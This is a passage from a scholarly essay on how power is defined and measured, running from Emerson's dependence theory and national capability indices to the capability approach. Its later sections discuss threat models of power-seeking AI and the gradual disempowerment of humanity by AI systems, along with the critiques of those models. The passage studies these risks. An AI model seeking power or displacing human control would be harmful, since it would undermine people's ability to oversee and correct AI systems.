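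The formula fails on one of the 1983 networks, in which a central person is connected to three others, each of whom has one further neighbour. In the simulations, the three in-between positions again had the advantage, taking 15.21 points from the centre. But the formula always ranks the centre first, because each person's neighbours have, in total, exactly twice as many connections as that person, so changing β rescales all the scores equally. Bonacich fixed this by letting the outer people count towards their neighbours' scores but not the reverse, a change he called ad hoc. Without modification, the path index gives the in-between positions 2 and everyone else 0.

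Both indices cover only half of Emerson's theory. They measure how many alternatives people have but not how much anyone wants what a neighbour offers, which is what differed in the 1978 experiment. They also return to giving each person one number, although they calculate it from relations between people.

### Dependence in the formal measures

The measures from AI research can capture dependence if the model includes what A might refuse and where else B could go. Suppose all four doors of the hall need keys, and a B who is stuck in the hall gets nothing. The effect of A's refusal on B's average optimal value depends on who else can open the doors:

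| Who can open the doors | If A helps | If A refuses | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, for all four | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Only A for the red door, B for the others | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A and C, each for all four | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Like dependence in Emerson's theory, the loss falls as B's alternatives improve. But an average over possible goals doesn't show how much this B wants the red room. If B values it at 1 and every other room at 0.2, B loses 0.8 when A refuses in the second case, which is sixteen times the average loss. The modeller needs to know B's actual goals to measure A's power over this B.

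Guaranteed value raises the coalition problem again. In the third case, B is safe from the worst that A could do alone. But if the modeller assumes the worst that A and C could do together, B's guaranteed value is 0, and a second key-holder appears to be worth nothing to B.

In a network of three traders in a line, B's power can change while the actions available to B stay the same. B is in the middle, with A and C on either side, and can make one trade worth 24 points. B demands either 12 or 23 points, and whoever accepts gets the rest. While both neighbours are present, each knows that the other will accept the one remaining point if they refuse it, so B can get 23. Suppose that when C leaves, A refuses the higher demand, knowing that B has nobody else to trade with. B can still make the same two demands, but can now get at most 12.

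| Neighbours | B demands 12 | B demands 23 | B's empowerment | B's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | B gets 12 | B gets 23 | 1 bit | 23 points |
| A only | B gets 12 | B gets 0 | 1 bit | 12 points |

B's information-theoretic empowerment doesn't change, because each demand still leads to a different result. B's average optimal value under independent uniform rewards doesn't change either. As with the jobs in Gary, the loss shows up only if the modeller assumes that B prefers more points to fewer.

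If B demands 12 points and C would accept, A's refusal makes no difference to B's profit, so the channel from A's choice to that profit has a capacity of 0 bits. Once C has left, A decides whether B gets 12 points or nothing, and the capacity is 1 bit. By Emerson's equation, A has gained power over B because B has become more dependent on A.

To calculate any of this, the modeller has to know why A accepts or refuses. A program that observed A while C was present would learn that A accepts demands for 23 points. If it treated A's probability of accepting as fixed, it would predict that B could still get 23 after C left.

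## Resources or results: how the power of states is measured

Emerson measured A's power by how much B depends on A. Scholars of international relations have more often measured it by A's resources. This older approach treats power as a possession made up of population, territory, industry and armed forces, which an observer can add up. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) defends the view that power is an effect one state has on another. Baldwin argues that nobody can say how much power A has without specifying whom A might influence and to do what, and that this applies to the bases of power as well as to its exercise.

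Jeffrey Hart's *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976) distinguishes control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes. In the hall, A might own the keys, be able to send B to the red room, or be able to keep the library empty by some means. Hart preferred the third approach, partly because it allows for outcomes that nobody controls alone. A single member of OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters, cannot afford to raise the price of crude by itself, because buyers would switch to cheaper exporters. B is in a similar position at the heavy door, which opens only if two people push.

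Hart drew on a model by the sociologist James Coleman, in which each actor has some control over each event and some interest in it:

power of an actor = the sum, over events, of (its control of the event × the event's value)

value of an event = the sum, over actors, of (the actor's interest in it × the actor's power)

Each definition refers to the other, but the equations can be solved together. Suppose A alone decides whether the library opens, and B alone decides whether the kitchen opens. A's interest is 20% in the library and 80% in the kitchen, while B's is divided equally. A's power equals the value of the library, which is 0.2 × A's power + 0.5 × B's power. If the two powers add up to 1, A has 0.38 and B has 0.62. B has more because A cares more about what B controls than B cares about what A controls, which is Emerson's principle applied to events. The calculation requires figures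 for control and interest, and Hart suggested asking several judges to estimate them.

### Adding up what a state has

Resources are easier to count. The best-known count is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the Correlates of War project publishes for every state since 1816. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, it is the most common measure of power in research on conflict. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* defines it as the average of a state's shares of the world total on six indicators:

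index for state i = 1/6 × the sum, over the six indicators, of (state i's amount ÷ the total for all states)

The table applies the formula to two invented states.

| Share of the world total | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 2% |
| Urban population | 18% | 3% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 15% |
| Energy consumption | 6% | 15% |
| Military personnel | 20% | 5% |
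| Military spending | 4% | 20% |
| Index (average) | 0.12 | 0.10 |

X ranks first because it has many people and soldiers, although Y produces almost four times as much steel and spends five times as much on its forces. This order depends on the equal weights, which also make the index sensitive to a mistake in any one column. An early version of the data listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15,200 units instead of 1,004, and this typing error raised Russia's index from 0.05 to 0.11.

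To predict the result of a confrontation, researchers usually turn the index into a capability ratio, which is state A's score divided by the sum of A's and B's scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes between states barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a score from the same data that did better by an order of magnitude. So the six indicators contain much more information about who will prevail than their average does. The new score measures something narrower than "national power", because Carroll and Kenkel fitted it to the results of one kind of contest.

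Michael Beckley proposed a simpler replacement in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argued that the usual indicators exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries, because they count what a country has without deducting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. His rough measure of what is left over is

GDP × GDP per person,

where GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. If X has a GDP of 200 and a population of 400, and Y has a GDP of 100 and a population of 25, then X's economy is twice as large, but X scores 200 × 0.5 = 100 and Y scores 100 × 4 = 400. Beckley found that measures of this net kind predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past two centuries more accurately than gross ones. They account for Britain's victories over China in the nineteenth century, for example, when China had the larger economy.

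The formula is equivalent to GDP squared divided by population, so it magnifies any error in GDP. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen 2026), a guide to current practice, points out that Nigeria's estimated GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014, when statisticians updated how they calculated it. That revision would have made Nigeria about 3.6 times as powerful on Beckley's measure.

### Why the better-resourced side loses

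Neither formula would have predicted the result in Vietnam, where the United States was far ahead of North Vietnam in both total and net resources. Baldwin calls such cases "the paradox of unrealized power" and compares two explanations. One is that the stronger side lacked the skill or will to convert its resources into results. The other is that analysts counted the wrong resources for the task. Baldwin likens the loser in this second explanation to a player with a good bridge hand in a game of poker. The ability to deter an attack on one's own territory is different from the ability to win over the population of a distant country.

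Baldwin prefers the second explanation because the first lets analysts blame A's failure on clumsy or timid leaders, however badly they estimated A's resources. In his example, an analyst counts two-headed goats as a power resource and, when a country with many of them loses a world war, concludes that its leaders lacked commitment. If skill and will matter, an estimate of A's capabilities should include them from the start. It should also include facts about B, since threatening to beat B gives A no power if B is a masochist, however skillfully A makes the threat.

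But after any defeat, an analyst can use Baldwin's explanation to defend a mistaken estimate of power by saying that the resources were suited to a different contest. The explanation is testable only if the analyst specifies the contest and the relevant resources beforehand.

Kitchen, by contrast, thinks few people would conclude from the American failure in Vietnam that the United States had been less powerful than North Vietnam, even in that relationship. That conclusion would commit Morriss's exercise fallacy. A side with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten, so a single defeat cannot refute a measure of power. But if a measure predicts the outcomes of many disputes only slightly better than guessing, that is much stronger evidence against it, and bad luck or bad leadership in particular cases cannot explain the result.

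### Resources that do not transfer

The question underlying this dispute is how fungible resources are, meaning the degree to which a resource that is useful in one area also works in another. Money is highly fungible, so the owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory. Baldwin argues that politics has nothing comparable to money. A state that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange that ability for leadership of the developing countries.

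Some political resources are useful in more situations than others. Baldwin expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be useful in most situations, but he thinks no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is for buying things. Some resources become liabilities when the task changes. Nuclear weapons hinder a country that wants one of its citizens to become secretary-general of the United Nations, and threatening voters with them would certainly lose a candidate the election for mayor of New Haven.

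Baldwin also uses this argument against preparing for the worst case. Saving money helps with small emergencies as well as large ones, but a state that arms itself for a nuclear first strike may weaken its deterrent, and one that prepares to dominate the world militarily will find it harder to win friends. For the same reason, B would plan badly if it relied only on guaranteed value, which assesses B's position by the worst that A could do. B might give up a great deal in likely situations to be slightly safer in one that will probably never occur.

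If resources do not transfer, a single total for national power has no clear meaning. Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, nevertheless calculated one for forty countries in 1975:

perceived power = (population and territory + economy + military) × (strategy + will)

The second bracket was meant to account for conversion. Cline gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units and the United States 35, partly because he scored Soviet strategy at 0.8 and American strategy at 0.3. Baldwin objects that the formula applies the same multiplier whatever a state is trying to do and whomever it is trying to influence. Cline gave high marks to states with clear plans for expanding their power, so the total assumed a particular kind of contest. He did not describe that contest until late in his book.

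Kitchen accepts most of this criticism and advises governments to assess one issue area at a time. Adding up components works best in economics, finance and technology, where many components have a price. It works less well for armed forces, because ships, satellites and cyber units have no common measure unless the analyst specifies the war they would be used in. Even within one area, the analyst has to explain how a resource would produce an effect, and whether a state's advantage depends on its rank, the size of its lead or its place in a network. For example, the United States gains leverage from the dollar's central position in world payments, which a count of its banks would not reveal.

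To assess how advantage turns into influence, Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games, in which people play the parties and respond to one another. Unlike a table of resources, repeated rounds can show whether a stronger but less committed side loses interest while the weaker side keeps returning to the issue. The results depend on how well the players imitate the real parties, and Kitchen values simulations more for the questions they raise than for any definite answer. He also warns against rankings and dashboards that turn an indicator into a goal. During the Vietnam War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead as a main measure of performance, with harmful effects on both military behaviour and strategy.

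### Power as whatever helps with many goals

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied a version of the resource approach to AI. He described power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, computing power and political influence would all qualify. The definition suits his argument about what an AI system with unknown goals would have reason to acquire.

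Carlsmith's definition makes fungibility part of the meaning of power. The resources near the top of Baldwin's list qualify, while a resource with a single use counts for little. Yet the password to one city's water supply helps with very few objectives and could give its holder great power over the people who live there. Resources also don't always convert into influence. An AI system that acquires money or computing power, as predicted, would not necessarily be able to make people do anything in particular, just as the wealth of the United States did not enable it to win the war in Vietnam. Measuring resources can also underestimate power, since a system that was unusually good at persuasion or planning might achieve a lot with few of them. Carlsmith's phrase "in a given environment" leaves room for these details but does not specify them.

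Average optimal value avoids part of the difficulty because it is not a count of resources. A key raises B's score only if the model contains a door that the key opens, so the measure is closer to Hart's control over outcomes. But it assumes perfect conversion, meaning that B makes the best possible use of every option. In the faulty hall, where the doors lead to a random room 40% of the time, B's score is 0.68. If the doors all work but B is confused and walks through a random door 40% of the time, B fares exactly as badly as in the faulty hall, yet average optimal value is 0.80. Information-theoretic empowerment likewise stays at 2 bits.

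Turner and colleagues' correction for what the agent knows would not help here, because B knows which door to take. The assumption of perfect planning matters most in comparisons between people and AI systems. If a system plans almost perfectly and a person often blunders, equal scores will overstate what the person can achieve in practice.

Averaging over goals also hides scope. If B has keys to only the red and blue rooms, and C has keys to only the library and the kitchen, both score 2/3 under independent uniform rewards. But if the dispute is over who can get a book, only C has any relevant power.

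### An index of power over AI

In 2025, researchers in the United States and Australia proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to track how power is shifting among the groups that build, govern, study and use AI. They begin with technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, and expect to divide these further. The index does not contain any measurements yet, but its designers have worked out what it should measure and how experts might agree on the details.

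The index's designers take the relational side of the old argument about power. For each ordered pair of groups, A and B, the index would describe A's power over B by six components. Four are Dahl's base, means, scope and amount (which the designers call "degree"), and the other two are the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B of complying. A company's bases might include data and computing power, and its means of influencing universities might include research funding and job offers to their staff. Four groups make twelve ordered pairs, so even the simplest version would need 72 entries.

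The designers want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators by the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity matters because some of the experts would have power over others. The published index would contain a profile of each group, a set of scores for each pair of groups and a written report. It could also combine a group's pairwise scores into an overall profile.

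The designers consider it futile to sum up a group's total power in one number, and they warn that the components may not be comparable. They also admit that the indicators will be imperfect. A count of press releases, for example, would not fully measure a company's influence over what the media discuss. The index also would not show how power ought to be distributed. The aim is not to eliminate every disparity, since governments should presumably have more power than companies to make regulations.

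Given these limits, the word "disparity" raises a problem that Dahl would have recognised. Finding that companies have gained on governments means comparing a company's power to influence legislation with a government's power to fine the company, and the two differ in scope. Changes in a single entry over time are easier to interpret. If the share of AI researchers who depend on companies for computing power rises from one year to the next, the companies' base of power over them has probably grown. Only evidence about what the researchers then do differently would show a change in the degree of that power.

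The proposal also focuses on power-over that somebody exercises. Its designers say they could extend the framework to control of agendas and preferences. As it stands, though, a company that never had to lobby because legislators anticipated its reaction could score low on means, as US Steel would have in Gary. In their work on international politics, Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall include some forms of power that no particular actor holds, which is a further problem for any index built from pairs of actors.

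## Power without a holder

Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape people's ability to control their own fate. Nobody has to intend these effects, and sometimes nobody controls them.

They classify power by two questions. Does it work through what existing actors do to one another, or by making the actors what they are? And is the connection between people direct, or does it run through a whole society? The answers give four types:

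| Type | How it works | Example | In the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly controls another's actions or circumstances | A great power forces another state to change its foreign policy | A bolts a door |
| Institutional | Actors affect distant others through rules that no single actor fully controls | Voting rules favour an organisation's founders decades later | An old entry rule keeps B out of the library |
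| Structural | A relation creates two positions that exist only through each other, with unequal capacities | Master and slave, or capital and labour | B is a tenant and somebody else a landlord |
| Productive | Shared categories and knowledge make people into particular kinds of people | "Civilian" and "combatant" in the laws of war | Everyone, including B, learns that B is not the library type |

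Compulsory and institutional power presuppose people who already have interests. Structural and productive power help determine what those interests are, as in Lukes's third dimension, but don't require a particular actor to do the persuading. One case can involve several types. The United Nations' Global Compact asks companies to follow certain principles. Activists can use the principles to shame companies (compulsory power), and new rules can constrain companies (institutional power). The Compact's founders also hoped to create a new kind of company that would regulate itself (productive power).

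### People as products of power

The idea of productive power owes most to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power forms people as well as acting on them. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he discussed Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see the guard. Since somebody may be watching at any moment, the prisoners learn to watch themselves. They behave the same way when the tower is empty, so M for the guard's presence is 0.

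Although a prison has someone in charge, Foucault thought that techniques like those used there had spread through schools, barracks, hospitals and factories without anyone planning the overall spread. A school examination, for example, compares each pupil with a norm. Teachers then treat the pupil as gifted or backward, and the pupil may come to agree.

Critics such as the philosopher Nancy Fraser objected that Foucault gave no clear grounds for preferring one arrangement of power to another. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward tried to provide such grounds. In *De-Facing Power* (2000), she treated power as a set of boundaries, including laws, norms and social identities, that define what is possible for everyone, even the privileged. For example, teachers and students can defy what people expect of them, but they risk losing jobs, grades or respect. *On power and responsibility* (Hayward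 2006) evaluates such boundaries by how well they allow the people they affect to help change them.

### Whether power needs someone to hold responsible

Lukes thinks power must belong to agents, whether individuals or groups. Hayward and Lukes debate this in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), using housing in American cities as an example. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new homes, but less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. The officials who ran the programme clearly had power over the people they excluded.

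Hayward focuses more on what happened afterwards. The programme had given white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods exclusive. Because suburbs set their own zoning rules and spend their own taxes, the owners could act on that interest by keeping out rented apartments. People who could have lived in the suburb only as renters had no vote there. The exclusion therefore outlasted the discriminatory policy, even though a family that moved to a suburb for lower taxes might have meant no harm.

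Lukes replies that we identify the powerful partly to hold them responsible. On his view, officials who could challenge exclusionary zoning have power even if they do nothing and intend nothing. But to the extent that the pattern results from many families' uncoordinated choices, he attributes it to structure rather than power. He worries that the powerful will blame "the system" for their own failures. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials said that the constitution made state and local authorities the first responders. A Michigan sheriff ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending help, which showed that officials could act differently.

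Hayward points out that people can also make the opposite excuse. A defender of segregated housing can say that nobody intended it, so nobody needs to change it. She borrows the philosopher Iris Young's idea of political responsibility, which holds that people who together sustain an unjust arrangement should work to change it, even if none of them deserves blame. Lukes accepts that responsibility can be political as well as moral, and that structural constraints deserve criticism. Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "power". Guzzini (1993) proposed keeping it for agents and using "governance" for effects that are not due to any particular agent, but Barnett and Duvall reject the division because they think governance always involves power. Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, but in *A conversation on power and republicanism*, an exchange with Mark Haugaard, he agrees that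 many inequalities are unintended structural effects and still matter morally.

The title of the dialogue alludes to John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot a man who has come to knock down his house with a tractor. The driver answers that another driver would soon take his place, that he has orders from the bank, and that the bank has orders from the East to make the land profitable. If the house will fall no matter who drives, the driver's M is 1 − 1 = 0. The bank president's M may be 0 too. But M for the requirement to make a profit could be 1, if the house would stand without it. A modeller can calculate this by intervening on the requirement instead of on a person. Lukes would still ask whether somebody higher up could have changed the requirement.

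### Systematic luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding thinks many people who benefit from a social arrangement are lucky rather than powerful. He builds on Brian Barry, who defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if the way society is structured gets it what it wants without it having to act.

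Suppose a three-person committee decides by majority vote whether entry to the hall's rooms is free. B is a member and wants free entry. If both colleagues want it too, B gets it without voting, so B has a luck of 1 and a decisiveness of 0. Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the preferences that other people might have. If each colleague is equally likely to be for or against free entry, B's side wins in three of the four combinations, so B's power is 0.75 whatever the colleagues actually want. But by the same calculation, an outsider with no vote would score 0.5, because the committee would choose the outsider's preferred result half the time. Like average optimal value, the definition counts luck that it was meant to exclude.

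Dowding's main example is capitalists. Elections and short time horizons discourage governments from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists can often get what they want without intervening. To tell whether capitalists are powerful or merely lucky, he suggests looking at whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests.

Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what investors do. They also object that "luck" does not explain how an advantage arose or why it lasts. Scandinavian countries distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices affect how much power capitalists have. Dowding says that workers fail to organise because collective action is difficult. Lukes and Haglund answer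 that powerful people may have made it difficult. Their examples include weak American laws against firing union supporters and President Reagan's defeat of the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s.

They accept Dowding's warning that benefiting from something does not prove power over it. His test helps separate benefit from power, but it may support their view in the case of investors. If a tax rise would lead investors to move their money abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, investors can respond to a challenge without planning a political campaign. Investors as a group might determine the government's decision, even though one small investor would make no difference to it.

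### The same hall under two rules

The formal measures require an agent with actions, but they do not require anyone to have power over that agent. They represent social structure through the available actions and their results. Suppose B has two tokens and C has four. Under one rule, entry to every room is free. Under another, entry to the four rooms costs one, two, three and four tokens, with the library costing three.

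| Rule | B's empowerment | B's average optimal value | C's empowerment | C's average optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Each room charges its own fee | 1 bit | 0.67 | 2 bits | 0.80 |

The second rule formally treats everyone alike, but B loses 1 bit under it and C loses nothing. The modeller can attribute the whole difference to the rule, because nothing else has changed. No doorkeeper needs to have any power over B. Suppose any doorkeeper who refused to collect the fees would immediately be replaced by someone who collected them. Then M would be 0 for any doorkeeper's decision and 1 for the rule's effect on whether B can enter the library.

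Hayward's standard also requires calculating B's influence over the rule. If B sits on the committee and each colleague is equally likely to vote either way, free entry passes with probability 0.75 when B votes for it and 0.25 when B votes against it, so B's M is 0.5. If only people who can afford the library may join the committee, B's M is 0, much like that of the would-be renters who have no vote in the suburb. Two people could therefore have the same options today but very different power to change the rules that set those options.

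### When the model itself is a product of power

The calculation works because B is the same person under both rules. This is harder to assume for structural and productive power. Some rules create the actions and positions they govern. Nobody can vote without rules that define voting, or be a master where slavery does not exist. A modeller who compares a society before and after a change in such rules has to decide which actions and positions in one correspond to those in the other.

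Suppose a school has taught B that libraries are not for people like B, so B never considers going in, even though the door is open. If the modeller lists everything B could physically do, B scores 2 bits. If the modeller lists only what B would consider doing, B scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the modeller treats the lesson as a change in B's goals, the score stays at 2 bits, as it did when A persuaded B. All three choices are defensible, and the formula gives no basis for choosing among them.

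A modeller can partly remedy this by making B's self-understanding part of the state, as Carroll and colleagues did with preferences and beliefs, and comparing what B would want and consider after two different schools. But the comparison shows only how the schools differ. The categories in the model also have a history. Barnett and Duvall note that ideas about gender shape who counts as a civilian or a combatant, which protects some people and puts others at risk of death. A modeller who treats those labels as neutral descriptions builds that effect into the model's starting point.

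### Losing influence without a takeover

AI could shift power in a way similar to these cases. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and states even if no AI system tries to seize it. People influence these institutions explicitly, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot work without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and those people can refuse.

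If AI systems do this work more cheaply, people are needed less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens. In Emerson's terms, citizens lose power over a state when it finds another source of what they provide. Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that destroyed the communities that held them used to die out too, but AI systems could keep such ideas going.

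Competition would make the process hard to stop, because firms and states that kept people in charge could fall behind those that did not. A remedy in one area might create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI profits and shared them out, people would have an income but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people stay prosperous but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment if they struggle to meet basic needs.

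Some writers instead treat AI systems as holders of power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose counting certain advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not need this assumption, because it requires only that people and institutions follow their own local incentives.

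### How convincing the scenario is

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI systems that do not do what people want or leave power with a small group of humans. Wages might disappear, but income would then go to the people who own capital, and they could have AI systems invest for them. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But he accepts that markets and competition could disempower most people without anyone deliberately grabbing power.

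In a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems. If several small states in an arms race sent brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or find new ways to outmanoeuvre one another. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and thought the disagreement depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

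Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and this could slow or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but largely as something a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress. They make a good case that the pressures exist, but they do not estimate how strong those pressures are compared with the resistance, and whether people end up disempowered depends on this.

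### What an agent-by-agent measure would report

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly. The committee example shows what such a framework would have to include. Suppose the three members now decide whether to build a park or a data centre next door, and each of B's colleagues is equally likely to favour either. Later, AI makes construction so cheap that the hall has sixteen rooms, all free to enter. The committee also starts following an AI system's recommendation in 90% of its decisions. The system recommends each option half the time, whatever the members want.

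| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B's empowerment over B's room and the committee's decision | 2.19 bits | 4.00 bits |
| B's M over the decision | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| M of all three members voting together | 1 | 0.10 |
| M of any one AI supplier | none exists | 0 |

B's total score nearly doubles because the extra rooms add 2 bits, while the loss of influence over the committee subtracts only about 0.19. No supplier appears to have gained power either, if the committee could replace any system with a rival that makes the same recommendations. But if all the rival systems changed their recommendations together, the probability of a park would change by 0.90. Checking each person and company separately would miss the shift in power, but measuring the three members' joint influence over the decision would detect it.

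Even this loss might be harmless delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. If the committee could vote next month to stop using the system, its members would still have control over a longer period, though a model that covered only one decision would not show it. But the members might be unable to use that vote in practice, because they no longer understand the decisions well enough to make them or because the town would lose its income if it stopped using the system.

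Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. These could show how much control people have handed over to AI systems, but not whether they could take it back. To learn that, researchers would need evidence of what happens when people try to overrule an AI system or do without it.

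## The capability approach and the counting of options

In the committee example, B's total score rose because gaining twelve rooms outweighed losing a say over what got built next door. Whether B was better off depends on what B could use the rooms and the vote for, which a number of bits doesn't measure. The capability approach starts from this question. Amartya Sen introduced the approach in a 1979 lecture, and Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. Both judge people's situations by what they can really do and be, not by how satisfied they feel or how much they own.

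### What a person can do and be

Sen calls the things a person does or is "functionings", such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and moving about freely. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings within that person's reach. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. Foster (2010) reports in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* that Sen defines capabilities as real freedoms to do and be the things that people "value and have reason to value". The phrase "have reason to value" allows for adaptive preferences, since people who have stopped wanting clean water still have reason to value it.

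The idea of capability is close to power-to. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) defended a "positive" conception of freedom, which concerns what a person can actually choose to do and not only whether others interfere. The economist Frank Knight had thought it a misuse of words to say that people too poor to buy something lack freedom, and preferred to call this "a deprivation of power". Sen thought the label mattered little as long as the deprivation itself got enough attention. He pointed out that many major famines happened when food was about as plentiful as usual. Landless labourers and fishermen starved because they could no longer get it, even though nobody had violated their rights.

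How much a resource enables someone to do varies from person to person. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation to express this:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the person's resources, c for personal characteristics such as eyesight or literacy, s for social conditions such as roads and norms, and f for the way the person uses the resources. The result, b, is a combination of functionings. The capability set contains every b the person could reach by choosing x and f, with c and s fixed at the moment of choice. Writers on the capability approach call c and s "conversion factors" because they determine how resources convert into functionings.

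Suppose the library in the four-door example is up a flight of steps, and B and C have identical keys. If B uses a wheelchair and C does not, C can reach one more room. A ramp would remove this difference, but a custom that kept people like B out of libraries would restore it. Sen objects to comparing people by their incomes because people with the same resources can differ in what they are able to do. Morriss objected to equating power with its vehicles for the same reason.

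In his Dewey Lectures of 1985, Sen also distinguished a person's well-being from the person's agency, which is the pursuit of whatever goals the person has reason to pursue, including other people's good. Suppose B hears somebody calling for help from a smoke-filled boiler room. B now has a chance to achieve something B cares about, so B's freedom as an agent has grown. But B will go in, so B's own well-being will probably suffer.

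Nussbaum thinks the approach needs a list, and hers has ten central capabilities. Three are staying alive, being healthy and being safe from assault. The others are using one's senses and imagination, forming emotional attachments, planning one's own life, living with other people, living with animals and nature, playing, and having some control over one's surroundings. She holds that everyone is entitled to each of them up to a threshold. Sen accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose but opposes a single list that theorists fix in advance, because he thinks people should decide what belongs on it through public discussion. Nussbaum replied in 2003 that praising freedom in general gives no guidance about justice, since some freedoms are trivial and others, such as husbands' traditional freedom to control their wives, should be abolished. The dispute resembles the problem of who lists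 the doors in a model. Whoever writes a fixed list controls what counts as a loss, and public discussion shifts that control to whoever dominates the discussion.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Comparing two people's freedom means comparing two sets of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for rankings of such sets that satisfy three axioms:

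1. Any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If an option is in neither of two sets, adding it to both does not change how they compare.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three. It counts the options, so a larger set always offers more freedom and sets of equal size always tie.

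The rooms in the hall show why. By the first axiom, the red room alone ties with the library alone. By the third, adding the kitchen to both preserves the tie, so red and kitchen together tie with library and kitchen. The kitchen alone also ties with the blue room alone, and adding the library to both shows that library and kitchen tie with library and blue. Red and kitchen therefore tie with library and blue, although the two pairs have no room in common. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size tie. By the second axiom, red and kitchen together are better than red alone, and adding the blue room to both makes three rooms better than two. The same step extends the result to larger sets.

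Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle "naive". Foster weakened their axioms one at a time to see which was responsible for it. If adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets offer the same freedom. If, in addition, adding an option to two sets that offer unequal freedom may make them equal, the axioms also allow rankings that count options up to a ceiling and ignore any beyond it. All of these rankings still depend only on the number of options, so the first axiom is mostly responsible for the counting result.

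Sen rejected that axiom. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) reproduces his example of wanting to walk home from the office. In one case his only option is to hop home on one leg, and in another it is to walk normally. He thought it absurd to say he has equal effective freedom in both. Larger sets raise the same problem. In a 1993 essay, he contrasted three options that a person sees as bad, awful and gruesome with three the person sees as good, excellent and superb. Both sets offer the same freedom if it is measured by the number of options.

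The same objection applies to information-theoretic empowerment, because with reliable actions empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options and so satisfies all three axioms. It assigns 0 bits both to being allowed only to hop and to being allowed only to walk, and it assigns 1.58 bits to three options whether they are gruesome or superb. In a limited defence of counting, Foster argues that the objection has little force if an analyst has no information about the quality of the options. He adds that economists usually do have some, in the form of people's preferences.

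### Adding quality and variety

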